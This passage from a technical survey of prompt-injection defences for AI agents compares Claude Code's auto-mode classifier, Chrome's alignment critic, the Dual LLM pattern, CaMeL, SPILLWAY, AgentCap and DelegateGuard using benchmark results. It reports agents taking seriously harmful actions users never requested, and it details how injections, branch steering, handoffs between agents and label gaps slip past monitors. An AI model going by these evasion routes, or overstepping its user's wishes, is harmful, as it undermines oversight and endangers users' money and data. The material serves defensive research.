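The drawback is that the classifier cannot see where the agent's information came from. If the agent wants to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. In the rental bill example, it would see a payment to an account the user had not named, whether the account number came from the company or the attacker.

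In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier, which never reads the attacker's text, blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

Handing work to another agent creates the same problem as a stored summary. Claude Code can delegate part of a task to a subagent, which treats the first agent's instruction as a message from the user. An injected task would therefore look authorised to the subagent's classifier, so a classifier checks the task at the handoff and can refuse it. It also reviews the subagent's actions afterwards, but if it finds a problem, it only attaches a warning to the result. According to Anthropic's reference for the tools,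 the first agent usually sees only that final result, not the steps behind it.

For most web pages, Claude Code uses a separate model call to read the text and gives the agent that call's answer instead of the page, according to Anthropic's security documentation. An earlier version of the documentation gave the purpose as avoiding "potentially malicious prompts". The separate call keeps the page's exact wording out of the agent's context, but the model writing the answer has read the page, so an injection could still influence the answer. By contrast, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers building their own agents, describes a tool that retrieves the full text for Claude to analyse. It advises developers worried about data theft to consider restricting the tool to known sites or turning it off.

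Google uses a comparable approver in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a User Alignment Critic that checks whether a proposed action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so a web page cannot poison it directly. Google Cloud states that the critic vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly". That seems too strong, because the agent still chooses which action to propose and could choose one that looks relevant to the task.

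Besides using the critic, Chrome limits the sites on which the agent can act, and the function that selects those sites does not read untrusted pages. The agent is also supposed to ask the user before making a payment or taking another important step. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison described in June 2026, restricts network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that an injection can still affect ChatGPT's answers in this mode.

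In August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. The agent unpacked a downloaded archive and ran code that looked ordinary but loaded a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. One reader pointed out that the model had not followed any malicious instructions from the website. Keeping injected instructions away from the approver therefore does little against this kind of attack.

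### Failures without a denominator

Case reports cannot show how often these failures occur, because almost all of them describe attacks that worked. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many attacks failed and how many succeeded unnoticed. In the Bedrock demonstration, for example, the user saw only a successful booking. Developers also seldom publish the attacks that a sanitizer stopped.

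In a public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. If these attempts were a random sample from a fixed population of attacks, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. But they came from volunteers, and Willison warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

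Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a commissioned test with 72 injection scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without it, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection the approver added. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against auto mode. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it.

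Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. These figures are closer to a field measurement than any case report, but they cover only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. They also combine the agent's own mistakes with any injections, so they do not give a separate rate for either.

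## Designs in which the model that reads cannot authorise actions

Some designers assume that any model that reads an outsider's text may end up following the outsider's instructions. They let the model extract information but authorise actions through something the text cannot instruct, such as a plan written beforehand, a fixed rule or a signed permission. Several of these designs stop nearly every attack in AgentDojo, and some come with guarantees that hold whatever the attacker writes. The designs still cannot verify that the account number in a rental company's email is correct.

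### A model that reads and a model that acts

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads text from outside. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and stores each result under a name such as `$VAR1`. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works as follows:

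1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model sees only the names. An injection in the email may take over the quarantined model and ruin the summary, but it cannot add a tool call, because the model that requests tool calls never reads the email. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. With four categories, the attacker gets at most two bits of influence over the privileged model.

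The quarantined model does much the same work as a sanitizer that rewrites an email, but the assistant never treats its output as trusted. The acting model handles only a reference to that output.

Willison still called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and one programming mistake that passes outside text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker who hijacks a summary can also use it to manipulate the user, for example by persuading them to paste an encoded copy of their private data into the attacker's website.

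Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a further weakness of the pattern in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the rental car bill. The privileged model has to rely on the quarantined model to find the account number, and an injection can make the quarantined model return the attacker's number. The privileged model then requests a payment to the account number stored in `$VAR2` without seeing it. Rajani and colleagues describe this kind of attack as a value attack.

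### Paying the bill with CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers proposed a system called CaMeL to deal with this. It keeps the two models, but the privileged one writes a complete program in advance, and the system tracks where every value in the program came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the steps with an emailed reminder. The rental car bill would go through the same steps.

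The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python. In simplified form, the plan might be:

```
email = get_email("December rental car bill")
bill = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

CaMeL's interpreter then runs the plan. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and who may read it. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the email, including the outsider's paragraph, and must answer in a fixed format. The interpreter attaches the email's label to the amount and the account number, because both came from the email.

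Before the payment, the interpreter calls a policy, a short function that a person wrote in advance. The policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. A typical payment policy requires the recipient to come from a trusted source. The account number came from an email, so the policy denies the payment, or the system asks the user to approve it.

The outsider's instruction to make a separate transfer fails because the privileged model wrote the plan, which contains only one payment, before the system fetched the email. But the outsider's paragraph may still have caused the quarantined model to return a different account number. The policy stops this too, but only by refusing every account number that comes from the email, including the rental company's real one, which has the same label as the attacker's.

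*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs, which avoids starting a plan that the policy will later stop. One of its sample rules forbids any payment whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. That rule would block payment of the rental car bill, because both the recipient and the amount depend on untrusted data.

### Labels on data instead of keys to resources

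The name CaMeL comes from "capabilities for machine learning". As Nikolaou and colleagues explain, these "capabilities" are labels that record a value's sources and permitted readers. They are not capabilities in Hardy's sense. Hardy's compiler could write to the statistics file because it held a capability for it, whereas the label on an account number does not itself permit a payment. The policy inspects the label and decides whether to allow the payment.

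CaMeL is therefore much closer to provenance tracking as Rajani and colleagues define it, though it also records who may read each piece of data, to protect secrets. As their analysis predicts, it stops value attacks but also halts many harmless programs.

Rajani and colleagues proved their result for a small formal language, whereas CaMeL has no comparable proof. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes several gaps in its tracking. One involves assignments that the program skips. Suppose the account balance is secret and a plan contains these lines:

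```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the third line sets `tmp` to false and labels it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label. The interpreter allows the email, which reveals that the balance is high. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The secret leaks because CaMeL labels a variable only when it assigns to it, and the fourth line assigns nothing when the balance is high.

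Another gap is in the code that lets the privileged model retry after an error. CaMeL does not track labels in this code, so each attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. An attacker would probably find this gap hard to use, since the privileged model writes the plan without reading the attacker's text. CaMeL also treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer text. This seems more worrying, because ordinary plans often insert values into text.

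### What a fixed plan guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines CaMeL's main guarantee and calls it control-flow integrity. The agent may make only the tool calls that a plan allows, and only the user's request and other trusted information may determine the plan. The guarantee holds however an attack is worded, because it does not depend on a model recognising the attack.

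A plan can contain conditions, however, and outside data may determine which branch runs. If the plan is to pay a late fee when the bill is overdue, a false claim that it is overdue triggers the payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Fake buttons can make such an agent take a harmful branch of its own plan. Rajani and colleagues call the same problem implicit influence.

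The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: one that searched a database of job applicants, one that sent messages, and an orchestrator that directed both. The user wanted a summary of the applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to also send the data to an outside email address. The planning models of the database agent and the orchestrator never read this instruction, but the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as its user's words and wrote a plan that sent the Slack message, then emailed the data to the attacker.

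All three agents had kept to their plans, but the untrusted text gained authority at the handoff, as it did in the Bedrock demonstration. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's output to another, any system of two or more such agents loses the guarantee as soon as one tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which it does not. The interpreter rejects a request if its instruction depends on any tool's output. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate agents had crossed from one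 agent to another as untrusted text inside a request. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without a defence, so this benchmark may be too easy to show what CaMeL adds for the newest models.

### How many tasks CaMeL can still complete

*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that two attacks succeeded in the CaMeL developers' AgentDojo evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The developers consider this outside the threats CaMeL addresses. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack.

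*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports new runs of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with and without CaMeL's policies. The table compares them with Randori, a similar agent that the same researchers built, with label tracking that they proved correct. The attack figures exclude the CaMeL runs that did not finish.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
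| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Most of the protection comes from writing the plan in advance. In 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needs a tool call or a file that a plan for the user's task would never include. The policies matter for the other 47, but they roughly halve the number of tasks the agent completes, because many banking tasks require it to act on something it has read. These figures are rough because they come from only 16 different tasks.

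Two attacks succeeded with the policies off because the plan let the attacker choose which tools the agent called. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. Such a plan still satisfies the definition of control-flow integrity.

Randori preserves most of the agent's ability to complete tasks by letting the planning model endorse certain values before it has read anything from outside. If the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a file, the plan can endorse the file's contents for that payment. Both successful attacks on Randori were repetitions of one case in which the attacker had replaced such a file. Without endorsement, the agent blocks this attack but can no longer do the user's task, because the genuine payment and the attack both depend on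 permission to trust the file.

Even with its policies off, CaMeL reduces task completion and increases token use. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for groups of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL's results were reasonable. On AgentDojo, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that for the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

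Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies require the user to approve too many actions, the user may start approving everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### SPILLWAY and the place where an address appears

CaMeL replaces the agent's usual way of working. In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) instead leave the agent as it is and check where each of its actions would send something. They observe that tools usually return important identities in separate fields, such as the sender of an email or the recipient of a past transaction. An outsider who writes an email can put any account number in the body, but cannot put one in the user's transaction history.

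SPILLWAY's central rule uses this difference. Let *T* be the user's request, *U* the text of everything the tools have returned, and *I* the set of identities that read-only tools returned in typed fields, meaning fields that the tool declares to hold an address, a recipient or something similar. If the agent wants to send money or a message to *x*, and *x* appears in *U* but not in *T*, the rule admits the action only if

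*x* ∈ *I*, and *x* does not also appear in free text such as an email's body.

A name that the user gave is always an acceptable destination. The check allows a reply to the sender of an email because the address was in the sender field. It rejects an account number that appears only in the body of an email, regardless of the surrounding text. For a given request, history and action, the result does not depend on a model.

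The rule would refuse the real rental car bill, so SPILLWAY has two ways of making exceptions. First, additional fixed rules allow destinations that the user described indirectly. Second, a language model judges certain other refusals, and can restore the action only if it finds that the user's request implies this recipient and that the user asked for this action and content. Some refusals never reach the judge, for example when the agent tries to give workspace access to someone whose name appears only in a tool's output.

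SPILLWAY also includes a sanitizer that uses fixed rules to remove forged conversation turns, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account has changed. The sanitizer records everything it removes, and the judge may not approve a destination that appears in that record.

Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with three models on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Under the benchmark's standard attack, no injection succeeded in any of the 12 combinations of model and task group, whereas an average of 30.5% succeeded without a defence. When there was no attack, the agents completed 52.2% of tasks with SPILLWAY and 54.0% without it. The defence added less than one model call and less than half a second per task. The models were fairly small, and Lim and colleagues did not run CaMeL for comparison.

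This test unfairly favoured the sanitizer, because one of the sanitizer's rules removes text marked off in the way that AgentDojo's standard attack marks its injections. The agent therefore often never read the attack. An experiment with the sanitizer and the judge switched off is more informative, because its result does not depend on the attack's wording. With one of the three models, the central rule and the other fixed checks were enough to stop every attack on all four groups of tasks.

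The judge is more dependent on the sanitizer. When Lim and colleagues ran the judge without the sanitizer, the agent completed slightly more banking tasks, but the judge approved a transfer to the attacker's account. The user had asked the agent to "pay the bill", and the attacker's account looked like a plausible destination. The judge also accepted an attacker's address as a meeting participant. When the sanitizer was on, it removed the text containing the attacker's account, so the account never reached the judge.

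The protection for the rental car bill therefore still depends on recognising the injection. The benchmark *AutoDojo* (2026) generates optimised injections with unfamiliar wording. Between 0.7% and 1.4% of them succeeded against an earlier version of SPILLWAY, depending on the group of tasks. Lim and colleagues then added rules about addresses and changed accounts, and none of the 389 attacks worked, though four of them had served as examples for the new rules. On a separate set of 144 banking attacks, 1.4% still succeeded.

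These rates are low, but nobody had optimised the attacks against SPILLWAY. The injections from PISmith, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning, were not optimised against it either, and 0.6% of them succeeded. An attacker who targeted SPILLWAY would probably write a bill with a false account number and no suspicious phrases, leaving the decision to the judge.

### Short-lived permissions for single actions

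*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses capabilities in something closer to the original sense. An agent in the AgentCap system has no standing permission to use a tool. A program outside the model checks each request and, if it approves, issues a signed token for one kind of action on one resource. In the paper's sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must already have permission to look up the balance, and must declare that it is paying a bill or sending a payment.

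The declared purpose offers little protection by itself, because a hijacked model can declare any purpose. The resource in the sample policy is the account's transfer function rather than a particular payee, so the token, like the tool permissions in the framework study, would permit a payment to the attacker as well as one to the rental company. To prevent this, AgentCap checks the payee's provenance before issuing the token. It refuses a payee that appears only in untrusted content, which is again an obstacle to paying the rental car bill.

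*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) ties approval more tightly to the action by computing a keyed code from the complete request, including the recipient. A separate program verifies the code before it carries out the action. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the code no longer matches. The check guarantees that the system does exactly what the policy approved, but the policy may still have approved the wrong recipient.

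On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced attack success from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the agents completed 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively, with AgentCap than without it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmark's own tools and tasks, which probably helped, and froze them before the test. Some of the attacks that still succeeded only affected what the agent told the user. Others used an argument or a data source that the policy did not cover. The researchers have not yet tested AgentCap against attackers who adapt to it.

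AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8, and each refused request reduces it by 30%. The sample policy requires at least 0.8 for a payment. One refusal would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal actions to recover. An attacker who cannot redirect a payment might therefore still prevent it by provoking a single refused request.

### Passing permissions between agents

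*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies capabilities to agents that hand work to other agents. Each capability specifies its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the permitted destinations, and how many times agents may pass it on. An agent can only give another agent the same permissions or fewer. If the user cancels the task, every capability derived from it stops working.

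Suppose an agent is summarising a confidential contract and asks a second agent to format the summary. A clause in the contract tells the reader to send the terms to an outside website. The second agent may try to obey, but its capability lets it send text only to the user, so the request fails. It also cannot create a third agent with wider permissions than its own.

In a test with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 38 of 45 attacked workflows leaked data without a defence, and nine did with DelegateGuard. All nine involved code review. The agent had to comment in a repository that outsiders could read, and its comment included details of an undisclosed security flaw.

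Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor like theirs could not have prevented this. Their proposition covers any monitor that checks the actor, purpose, operation, data labels, destination and chain of permissions, but not the message's content or length. If such a monitor allows messages to a destination that an attacker can observe, some permitted message will reveal a secret there.

The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor allows. If the secret replaces the message's text and everything else stays the same, the monitor must also allow the new message, because it checks only the parts that stayed the same. The attacker then reads the secret.

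The argument depends on the harmless message and the secret one carrying the same labels. A system that reliably labelled the secret differently could tell them apart, as CaMeL tries to do with its record of permitted readers. In DelegateGuard, the agent that sends the message declares the labels itself, and a hijacked agent can leave one out. Better labels would not have solved the problem in the code review task, because the agent was allowed to send that destination data labelled as an undisclosed flaw.

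Tran-Truong and colleagues tried inspecting the content with a monitor that blocked every message containing the secret. It stopped all the leaks but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks required sending the same information to someone entitled to it. DelegateGuard also depends on the first capability being narrow enough. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to that capability, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

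### False content from or to a permitted party

All these designs restrict which actions an agent can take, where the results can go, or both. An attacker can still succeed within these restrictions by changing the content. For example, an injection may distort a summary that the agent sends to a permitted colleague. Lim and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from SPILLWAY's guarantee. False information may also come from a permitted party, as in the replaced payment file, and the agent then uses it to carry out a task the user requested.

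The rental car bill is an example of incoming false content. The next table shows what each design's rules imply if the account number appears only in the email's text.

| Design | Rental company's number | Attacker's number |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | pays | pays |
| CaMeL, policies on | refuses or asks the user | refuses or asks the user |
| Randori, if the plan endorses the email | pays | pays |
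| SPILLWAY, central rule only | refuses | refuses |
| AgentCap | refuses | refuses |

The two columns are identical because the rules depend on each number's source, and both numbers have the same source. SPILLWAY's judge can treat them differently, but only by using a language model to guess which one is right.

A system can get the number from a source other than the email. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a design that asks the user for any security-critical value that neither the request nor an authorised source can supply. This helps if the user has the number on a contract, but a user who copies it from the email approves the payment without checking the number.

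Past payments are a better source for regular bills. If the user has paid the rental company before, its account number is in the transaction history, where an email cannot change it. SPILLWAY's rule would admit that number from the typed field, as long as the text of the email does not repeat it. A first payment has no such record, so someone has to confirm the number with the company through a channel the attacker does not control.
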